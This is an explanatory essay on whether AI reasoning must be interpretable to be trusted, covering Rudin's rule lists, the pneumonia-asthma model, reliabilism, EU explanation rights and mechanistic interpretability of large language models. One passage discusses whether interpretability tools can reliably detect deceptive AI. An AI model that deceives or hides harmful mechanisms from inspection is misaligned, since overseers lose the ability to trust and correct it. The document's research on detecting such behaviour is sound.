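# Whether machine reasoning must be interpretable to be trusted, and why people resist it

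## What trust, interpretability and formality mean

In machine learning, a computer works out from examples how to turn an input into an output, instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. These systems read medical scans, screen loan applications and, more recently, write mathematical proofs. Many of them reach good answers by steps that no person can follow, and philosophers, computer scientists, doctors and lawyers disagree about when people may accept such answers. Some of the disagreement arises because "trust", "interpretable" and "formal" each have several meanings in this debate, and people often shift between them.

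### A classifier and a doctor

Suppose a clinic has a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or benign. It is right in 95 of 100 cases but gives no reasons. A doctor there is right in 90 of 100 cases and explains each verdict, for example by pointing to an irregular border, uneven colour or growth since the spring. When the two disagree, which verdict should the patient act on?

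These numbers are illustrative, and the five-point gap is an assumption made to sharpen the question. Real results are less clear-cut. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that assessed patients as they came through the clinic and found that AI and dermatologists performed about equally. The dermatologists caught 78.6% of melanomas and correctly cleared 75.3% of the other lesions. The review found a high risk of bias in the evidence, partly because nine of the studies had included only preselected lesions, such as those already under suspicion. An older review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, found that AI caught 87.0% of cancers and clinicians as a whole caught 79.8%, but it judged AI clinically comparable to expert dermatologists.

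A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of error a classifier makes. If 5 of every 100 moles are malignant, a program that always outputs "benign" is right 95% of the time but misses every cancer. The example therefore needs the further assumption that the classifier and the doctor see the same kinds of patient, and that the classifier does better on both cancers and harmless moles.

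### Written rules and learned weights

Some medical software is easy to follow. Doctors use a standard equation to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from nine items, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking history. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), the Stanford professor of medicine Nigam Shah says, "All that's happening inside this algorithm is multiplication and addition." A patient with the equation and a calculator could redo the calculation and see how much of the risk came from smoking.

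A learned classifier also multiplies and adds, but it uses many more numbers and gets them from training. The best-known skin-cancer classifier, which Esteva and colleagues reported in 2017, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on through a simple function, and the last layer produces a score for each diagnosis. In training, the computer compares the scores with the known diagnosis, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next batch of images. According to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*, Esteva's group started with a network already trained on 1.28 million images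 of a thousand kinds of ordinary object, then trained it further on 129,450 images of skin lesions. Nobody gave the network a rule about irregular borders, and according to *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, it generated its own diagnostic criteria.

Anyone who has the file can print the weights and follow the arithmetic, but that explains almost nothing about why the network labeled this mole "malignant". A network of this type has more than 20 million weights, and a typical one is a decimal such as 0.0137. In the heart-risk equation, a doctor can learn something about cholesterol from the number that multiplies it. The 0.0137 multiplies the output of an earlier unit, which mixes the outputs of many others, and its effect on the label depends on what the millions of other weights do with the same photograph.

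### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Reliance is the act of using a system's output. Any of the three can occur without the others. A patient may trust a poor classifier because the screen looks professional, people may distrust a good classifier, and a tired doctor may rely on a label she does not trust.

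Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something extra, but they disagree about what the extra is. The encyclopedia's example is an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray him. For the philosopher Annette Baier, the extra is the other party's goodwill, and for Russell Hardin it is the belief that the other party has taken one's interests into their own. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) concludes that if trust requires the right kind of motives, AI systems do not seem to be proper objects of it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, report that some writers call trust in artefacts a category mistake. This matters less for interpretability than it might seem, because someone who refuses to apply the word "trust" to machines still has to say when relying on one is justified.

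AI research mostly uses a thinner notion of trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives a careful version, in which a person trusts a model when she believes it can keep to a particular "contract" (for instance, to label melanomas correctly in a given group of patients) and accepts the risk that it will not. Her trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One way to test this is to secretly make the classifier worse and see whether her trust drops. If her trust stays the same because it came from the polished interface, it was unwarranted all along, even if the original classifier was excellent.

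Jacovi and Miller identify two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model really decides and finding that its reasoning fits one's idea of how such decisions should be made. A patient might trust a doctor in this way because the doctor cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses, and is only as good as the evaluation behind it. If the clinic tested its classifier only on pale skin, the score of 95 doesn't measure how well it works for patients with dark skin.

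The main dispute is over which of these routes should count. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, found a "fundamental tension" between writers who base trustworthiness on transparency and those who base it on demonstrated reliability, regardless of how the system works inside. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) sides with the first group, arguing that a system built to mimic human thinking has properties that depend on how it decides as well as what it does.

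Some reasons for distrust lie outside the model. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses a system certified by independent agencies to score people's risk of future illness, then raises premiums based on the scores. A customer may reasonably distrust this arrangement because the insurer would profit from overestimating risk, even if it never does so. A better explanation or test record would not remove that incentive.

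### What "interpretable" can mean

Most writers still divide interpretability the way the computer scientist Zachary Lipton did in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a model, even an opaque one. He then splits transparency into three properties.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. A decision tree with four questions is simulatable, and so is the heart-risk equation. The skin classifier is not, because it requires many orders of magnitude more calculations than a person could do in that time.

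Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive meaning of its own. A node in a decision tree, for example, might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton cautions that a parameter's meaning can seem plain yet depend on what else the model includes. In a simple model of flu risk, the number attached to vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

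Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will settle on a unique solution, even on unseen data. They have no such general guarantee for deep neural networks.

Post-hoc explanation takes several forms. A second model may generate a sentence explaining the verdict. A saliency map may highlight the pixels whose change would most affect the score, though changing a single pixel can make the map look very different. Or the software may retrieve the old cases that the network treats as most similar, so that the doctor sees five earlier melanomas beside the new photograph. All of these can be useful, but none is guaranteed to match what the network computed. Lipton describes a system in which a program chose moves in a game and a separate model learned to reproduce the explanations that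 human players had given for their own moves. The model's explanations could be plausible and still misdescribe how the program chose its moves. The doctor's reasons for her verdict on the mole are also post-hoc.

In practice, a model can have some of these properties without the others, which is why Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model is algorithmically transparent at any size, but nobody can simulate one with ten thousand inputs. It also stops being decomposable if engineers combine and transform its inputs until they mean nothing to a doctor. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact network.

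Interpretability still has no settled meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls it "ill-defined" and adopts Lipton's three kinds of transparency, but changes one of them. It defines algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A neural network with published weights would seem to meet that definition, although neural networks were Lipton's main example of models that lack algorithmic transparency.

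In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Broniatowski (2021) reserves "explanation" for an account of how an output came about and "interpretation" for what the output means to its user. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should visit a mechanic. A skin classifier that printed "see a surgeon this week" might therefore count as interpretable even if no one could tell how it worked.

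Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, complain that none of the standard definitions tells anyone how to test for the property, and they propose conditions that would. The basic one makes "the user can predict the model" exact. Let $P$ be the model, $P_h$ the simpler model in the user's head, and $\tau_X$ and $\tau_Y$ the translations of inputs and outputs into terms the user understands. The condition is

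$$\tau_Y \circ P = P_h \circ \tau_X$$

That is, running the model and then translating its output must give the same result as translating the input and then reasoning in one's head, for every possible input. Checking every case is impractical, since a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, about $10^{30}$. Passing would not be enough either, because a person might predict the classifier perfectly using a rule of thumb unrelated to how it works inside. So Barbiero and colleagues treat prediction as necessary and add three conditions: the model must discard information irrelevant to the task, its concepts must mean what the user's concepts mean, and it must have a form the user can reason about.

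For the argument over machine reasoning, the most useful sense of "interpretable" is slightly looser than simulatability. A model is interpretable if it is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. Having a post-hoc explanation does not make a model interpretable.

### Two meanings of "formal"

People who want machine reasoning to be "formal" may be asking for either of two quite different things.

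A formal model is stated as explicit rules or equations from which anyone can derive its outputs, as with the heart-risk equation. The boundary is a little soft, because a neural network is technically one enormous equation, and statisticians also fit the numbers in many small equations to data. A formal model is different because a person can state its terms and say what each stands for.

The other is a formal proof, which is written in a logical language so that a computer can check every step. The program that checks it is called a proof assistant, and the best known is Lean. Only the proof has to be checkable, whatever produced it. A neural network whose weights nobody understands can write a formal proof, and the check is as strict as it would be for a mathematician's proof.

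Having one does not guarantee the other. Although the heart-risk equation is a fully explicit model, no theorem shows that its estimates are true of patients. One can prove that the equation yields 12% for a certain person, but only observation can show whether 12 in 100 such people go on to have a heart attack or stroke. The same is true of the skin classifier. "This mole is malignant" is a claim about tissue, which a pathologist settles with a microscope. Mathematicians might prove that small changes in brightness never alter the classifier's output for a given photograph, but this would not prove that the output is correct.

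### Three sources of opacity

A process is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know the steps that matter. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, which need different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. A company may keep its model or data to itself, and disclosing them would solve the problem. Esteva's group had not released its training or test images, so outsiders could not reproduce or validate the result, according to *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*.

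People may also fail to understand a model because they lack training. Most patients could not read the heart-risk equation, and a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree without knowing whether the branches make medical sense. Teaching helps, and so does having an expert read the model for the patient.

The remaining source of opacity is complexity beyond any person. Even with all 20 million weights of the skin classifier, its training images and its code, the best specialists in the field could not go through the calculation and say why it came out as it did. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "essentially opaque" when no being with our limits could know all the steps that matter. It is often hard to tell whether a network is opaque in that permanent sense or only for now, because researchers keep finding new ways to analyse what networks compute.

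Opacity raises the question of non-human reasoning only when it comes from complexity. If a firm hides a simple formula, the complaint is against the firm. If a patient cannot read a formula that her doctor can, patients have always been in that position. When the steps are too complex for anyone to follow, people have to decide whether they need to follow them.

### The positions in dispute

On the inspection view, people should accept a machine's answer in a serious matter only if someone can examine the reasoning behind it. On the reliability view, a tested record of being right is enough, even if no one can follow the steps. On the proof view, a computer-checked formal proof establishes its conclusion, wherever the proof came from.

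Two further arguments appeal to human limits. The double-standard argument is that doctors and judges cannot show how their own minds really work either, so it is unfair to ask more of the machines that assist or replace them. The argument from cognitive limits is that some sound reasoning may be beyond human understanding, so requiring that people be able to follow every answer would exclude some correct ones.

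## The case that a model's reasoning must be open to human inspection

The demand to inspect a machine's reasoning is a milder version of an older one, that a model should be a theory of whatever it predicts. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a fairly simple equation for how nature turns inputs into outcomes, then used data to fill in its numbers. The other 2%, including Breiman, treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted well on new cases.

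Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from an equation fitted to data are about the equation, and apply to nature only if the equation resembles it. One of his examples used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Guessing that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a weighted sum that doctors know how to read, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees grown on randomly varied versions of the data, was wrong 12.3% of the time. Measurements 7 and 11 stood out as important in the regression, but 12 and 17 did in the forest. A forest that used only one of the latter two still made fewer errors than the full regression. Breiman concluded that the goal is "not interpretability, but accurate information".

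His own results are slightly more favorable to readable models than that. Logistic regression had an error of 15.7% when he gave it only measurement 12, lower than when he gave it all 19. The forest had led him to this simpler and more accurate regression.

The same dispute arose over language in 2011, when the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who fit statistical models to text. He said they defined success as "approximating unanalyzed data", whereas science should look for the principles behind the data. The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that accurate prediction is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right, and that people can learn from a model they cannot read by studying where it succeeds and fails. He also doubted that language has the kind of simple theory Chomsky wanted. "I before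 E except after C" is easy to state, but when Norvig checked it against a trillion words of English, it was right 75.3% of the time, less often than "I before E" with no exception, which was right 79.3% of the time.

Another of Norvig's examples shows why an explicit theory is useful. If $n$ Supreme Court justices all shake hands, there are $n(n-1)/2$ handshakes. A table of answers for zero to nine justices is just as accurate as long as the court has nine seats. If Congress added a tenth, the formula would give 45, but the table would have no entry. Similarly, a model that nobody can read may be right wherever its makers tested it, but its users have little basis for guessing what it will do elsewhere.

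### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In the best-known recent case for inspection, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin asks for less than Chomsky did. She asks only that people be able to follow the model, whether or not it captures how the world works.

Rudin starts with post-hoc explanation, mainly the kind in which a second, simpler model imitates the first. If the imitation always agreed with the original, people could use it instead. So if they still need the original, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and Rudin thinks this is enough to undermine trust in both.

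That last step is weaker than it looks, because a clinic could run both models on each patient and see whether they agree. The deeper problem is that two models can agree on an answer and reach it differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that the original computes from age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this may well be what happened. (A score can still affect racial groups unequally without using race as an input, so her point is about the explanation and doesn't clear COMPAS of bias.)

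An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Rudin also argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a model simple enough to follow need not predict less accurately when the data is structured, meaning that it comes in tables where each column stands for something meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. Her reason builds on Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell conflicting stories about one crime. With 30 variables, for example, there are about 140,000 possible equations that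 use five of them, and many may come within 1% of the best. Rudin argues that if the set of nearly-best models is large and varied, it probably includes one that a person can follow. This is a reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't prove that one exists for any particular problem.

Breiman had drawn a more sceptical lesson from the same effect. Each of those equations implies that different variables matter, so a person has no special reason to believe one just because it is easy to read. Both lessons seem partly right. A readable model lets a judge see how a defendant's score was calculated, but it does not explain why people reoffend. Rudin accepts this limitation for models built only to predict.

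She concludes that in high-stakes decisions people should use a model they can follow from the start, instead of a black box with an explanation attached. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a full black box. She bases this on long experience in medicine, criminal justice and energy, not on a systematic survey.

### A rule list for predicting re-arrest

Rudin's main example comes from work she did with Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. They used records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. The whole model fits in four lines:

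- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a computer found it by searching for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies person } i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

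The first part is the share of people in the training data whom the list misclassifies, and the second is a penalty for length. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

There are far too many possible lists to try them all. The program, called CORELS, builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best result that any completion of an unfinished list could achieve. If that is worse than the best complete list found so far, the program discards the unfinished list and every list that could be built from it. When there are no more lists to examine, the best one found is provably the best of its kind on the training data. On typical problems the program finds this list in seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes. The proof would be useful even if the list had predicted badly, because it would rule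 out a poor search as the cause.

On people left out of the training data, the list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which clerks have to enter correctly. Rudin points out that if they get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of the questionnaires will contain a mistake. (With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%.)

Because the list is short, its faults are easy to see. It predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with three. It also predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record. A defence lawyer could explain these faults to a judge in a minute. COMPAS may have equally odd faults, but nobody outside the company can check.

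The comparison is limited evidence about complex models. Rudin herself thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity. More relevantly, Angelino and colleagues got the same accuracy from rule lists as from random forests. But all these methods are wrong about one person in three, perhaps because the records contain little more that any method could use. The rule list also had racial disparities similar to those of COMPAS, so being able to read a model does not remove unfairness, though it makes unfairness easier to argue about.

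### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known evidence that inspection can catch a dangerous error comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network performed best. Given one random patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a separate model that learned readable rules from the same data had produced the strange rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

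Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they often went straight to intensive care and the treatment there helped them so much. A hospital that sent them home because the model rated them low-risk would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network because they worried that the network had learned similar patterns that nobody had spotted.

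Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used an additive model, which gives each factor its own curve, includes a limited number of terms for pairs of factors, and adds up the contributions. A doctor can see from the asthma graph that having asthma lowers the predicted risk, and correct the graph. The model predicted about as well as the most accurate opaque methods they tried.

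Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the error. Those patients had received the same care, so the ones with asthma did die less often, and a low-risk prediction for them would have counted as correct. The records show how people with asthma fared with intensive care, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how they would fare without it. A more accurate model would have learned the misleading pattern more precisely.

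Someone who already suspected that the neural network was mishandling asthma could have confirmed it by changing "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" and watching the predicted risk fall. The additive model has the advantage of showing the effects of factors nobody thought to check. It still takes a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous to see that something is wrong.

Image models can go wrong in a similar way. The philosopher Thomas Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), discusses a study of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on printed text, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such networks are likely to fail at a hospital that labels X-rays or positions patients differently. Grote doesn't think transparency is strictly necessary to prevent this, since larger and more varied training data might do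 so. But medical datasets are often small and contain too many misleading cues to remove them all.

### Whether the more accurate model helps patients more

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, defend interpretability even where it reduces accuracy. Patients benefit from a diagnosis only through what doctors do with it, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Suppose the doctors in the mole clinic get 90 verdicts in 100 right on their own, and the opaque classifier gets 95 right. If the doctors follow the classifier for only one patient in five, the clinic gets about 91 right. It would do better with a readable classifier that gets 93 right and that the doctors always follow.

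Hatherley and colleagues think doctors' preference for interpretable systems gives developers a reason to build them even if the preference is a prejudice, and they argue that it may not be one. Some pathologists want a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they then judge for themselves. For that job, knowing why the system marked an area may matter more than how accurate the system is overall.

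This argument is about what could happen. It depends on how much accuracy is at stake and on what doctors do with readable models, which experiments would have to show. In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool with a 2% error rate and no explanations, and a doctor with a 15% error rate who can explain everything. They say that most people involved would hesitate to trust the tool, but they give no evidence for this. The tool would make 130 fewer errors per 1,000 patients, so getting doctors to use it would probably help patients more than replacing it with a readable model.

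### Where interpretability costs accuracy

For structured data, the evidence that a model can be both interpretable and accurate is fairly good, although much of it comes from Rudin's own group. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize, and the black boxes predicted no better. In earlier work on New York's electrical grid, her team found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then fix.

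Breiman's results look worse for simple models. Using a random forest instead of a single decision tree cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters of the alphabet and from 5.9% to 2.9% in a breast cancer dataset, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. Part of the difference may come from how people built trees at the time. They chose one split after another without checking whether the whole tree was the best available, a weakness CORELS was designed to avoid. Rudin also blames publishing habits. Journals often reject papers that find no difference between methods, so researchers have little reason to tune the simple model carefully.

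Rudin acknowledges that her argument doesn't carry over easily to images and sound. A short rule about age in a table can be useful because age already means something, unlike a single pixel, so even a rule about only five pixels would be useless. She also accepts that the choice of algorithm affects accuracy for images and speech.

Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it compares the head, throat and feathers with stored examples, multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results. These comparisons are the actual calculation, not an explanation produced afterwards. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on, though harder to train. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a person can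 see that it matched two throats without knowing which features made them score as similar.

Grote distinguishes between strong and moderate interpretability by design. The strong version uses only simple models, such as short rule lists. The moderate version usually combines a deep network with parts that people can follow, as in a system for reading mammograms that compares cases somewhat as radiologists do. He thinks the strong version may not be feasible in medicine and that the moderate one is more promising. But the moderate version only partly meets the demand for reasoning open to inspection, since a person can follow only the last stages.

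Nobody has built even a moderately interpretable language model that matches the best opaque ones. Rudin's rule, to use the interpretable model when it is equally accurate, therefore doesn't apply to the systems that now write computer programs and mathematical proofs. Nor does Ramachandram and colleagues' advice that developers choose interpretable models "whenever performance requirements allow".

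### Looking inside large networks

To inspect a trained network, researchers try to find structure in it, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network to rewrite the activity of many units as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a list of millions. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas, but others have no obvious name. The researchers then trace which features strengthen or weaken others on the way to the output.

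In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model produced "Sacramento".

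Rudin's objection applies here too, because the second network only approximates the first. But the swap tests the explanation in a way that a saliency map doesn't. If the Texas features had played no part, changing them should not have changed the answer. The method's limited coverage is a harder problem. Lindsey and colleagues said that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

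Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees interpretability as a possible basis for trust. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hoped that by 2027 it would reliably detect most problems in a model, much as a brain scan can reveal disease, and he called it unacceptable for people to know nothing about how very powerful systems work. A few weeks later, Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that the tools are too imprecise to show that nothing has been missed, and that developers should use them as one safeguard among several.

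His team's own results suggested the same. In March 2025 it reported that features of this kind did worse than a much simpler statistical test at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to narrower problems on which it could measure progress.

Amodei and Nanda agree that the research is worth doing, but they differ over how much anyone could conclude from finding nothing harmful. Finding a harmful mechanism in a network, and confirming it by intervening, is a strong reason not to trust the model, while finding none is a much weaker reason to trust it. Someone who has read the rule list for re-arrest knows that it contains no other rules, but nobody can yet be sure of having found every mechanism in a large language model.

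### What European law requires

EU law gives people a right to some explanation of certain decisions, and the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's argument from public reason offers one defence of that right. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has entitled people subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

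The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on AI in certain listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring. A skin classifier would not normally be on that list, because the Act treats it as a medical device. The high-risk rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In practice, that probably also delays the right to an explanation, since it depends on a system counting as high-risk.

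Neither law requires an interpretable model. The court's wording arguably rules out an explanation that misdescribes what a system did, but a bank may still use a black box and explain its decisions afterwards. Rudin goes further and suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

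## The case that tested reliability is enough

Rudin's rule covers cases where a readable model does as well as an opaque one. When the opaque model does better, people who hold the reliability view would use it, provided someone has tested it properly. Their best-known argument is that doctors have long relied on treatments nobody could explain.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that if careful trials can justify prescribing such drugs, careful tests can justify using a classifier that is just as poorly understood.

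London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load because people know the relevant physics well. Medical theories are much less complete, and acting on them can do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because a theory of the disease implied that this would make it less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because the people taking them were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

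A doctor's explanation can therefore be plausible and false, and London thinks the trial is the better guide. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show benefits that make up for the missed diagnoses. Hatherley and colleagues answered this charge by arguing that doctors may ignore a system they don't understand.

London would require more of a model than high accuracy. He would limit each system to the specific task it was tested for, check it on data from varied settings, compare it with standard care in trials that measure how patients fare, and keep auditing it afterwards. On his account, the pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care.

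The history of drugs shows that people can be justified in using something without knowing how it works, but this argument applies only partly to classifiers. Researchers establish a drug's effect by giving it to randomly chosen patients, whereas they often test a classifier on old records. Aspirin has also stayed the same substance for a century, while an AI company may replace its model within months with a new version that has no track record.

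### What makes a process reliable

London's argument fits a theory of justified belief called reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too.

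Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted this theory to computer simulations, which go through far too many steps for a person to check, and called the result computational reliabilism. On this view, if a simulation is reliable and a researcher believes a claim about its results because of the simulation, her belief is justified, whether or not she can follow the steps. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the view to medical AI. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable, the staff are justified in believing that a recommended dose is right, even if nobody can reconstruct the calculation.

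In Goldman's version the process only has to be reliable, and the believer doesn't have to know that it is. That is little help to a hospital choosing between two dosing programs. Durán and Formanek therefore add a condition: researchers must have reasons to think that their methods of checking the process are reliable too. Those methods depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends. (Someone who inspects a model's reasoning has a similar problem, because she has to rely on her own judgement of what she reads.)

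They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its designers chose. Validation compares its results with observations of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see which results they share.
- A history of successes and failures with the techniques that went into the program.
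- Expert knowledge, both in building the program and in judging whether its results are believable.

A comparison of two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy illustrates robustness analysis. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second, 5% to 10% more of the population fell ill. Researchers therefore had better grounds for believing the predicted date than the predicted size. But the simulations had the same starting conditions, so their agreement on the date is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent models would be.

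Not all of this transfers easily to machine learning. No designer writes an equation for melanoma into a skin classifier, so verification can show only that the computer runs the network correctly. Most of the evidence that the classifier is reliable has to come from validation. Durán and Jongsma accept that some of the indicators need adjusting for AI, and they put particular weight on expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek had described expert knowledge as a rather weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

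Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't replace these indicators. Suppose a second program produces a heatmap showing how the classifier reached its verdict. The doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque as the classifier. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanation, and Rudin would agree with much of it. But it doesn't apply to her four-line rule list, which a judge can read without another program. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

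### An accurate classifier that Durán calls unreliable

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) makes clear that he means more by reliability than a high score. He discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network was about 95% accurate. To check that it hadn't just memorised the photographs, they assigned the two labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve.

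Durán argues that no one is justified in believing the face classifier's verdicts. What counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and criminology gives no reason to expect criminality to show in the distance between someone's eyes. He now sorts the evidence for reliability into three groups: how well the system performs technically, how well its concepts fit established science, and whether its results survive debate, replication and further testing by other researchers. The classifier does well only on technical performance.

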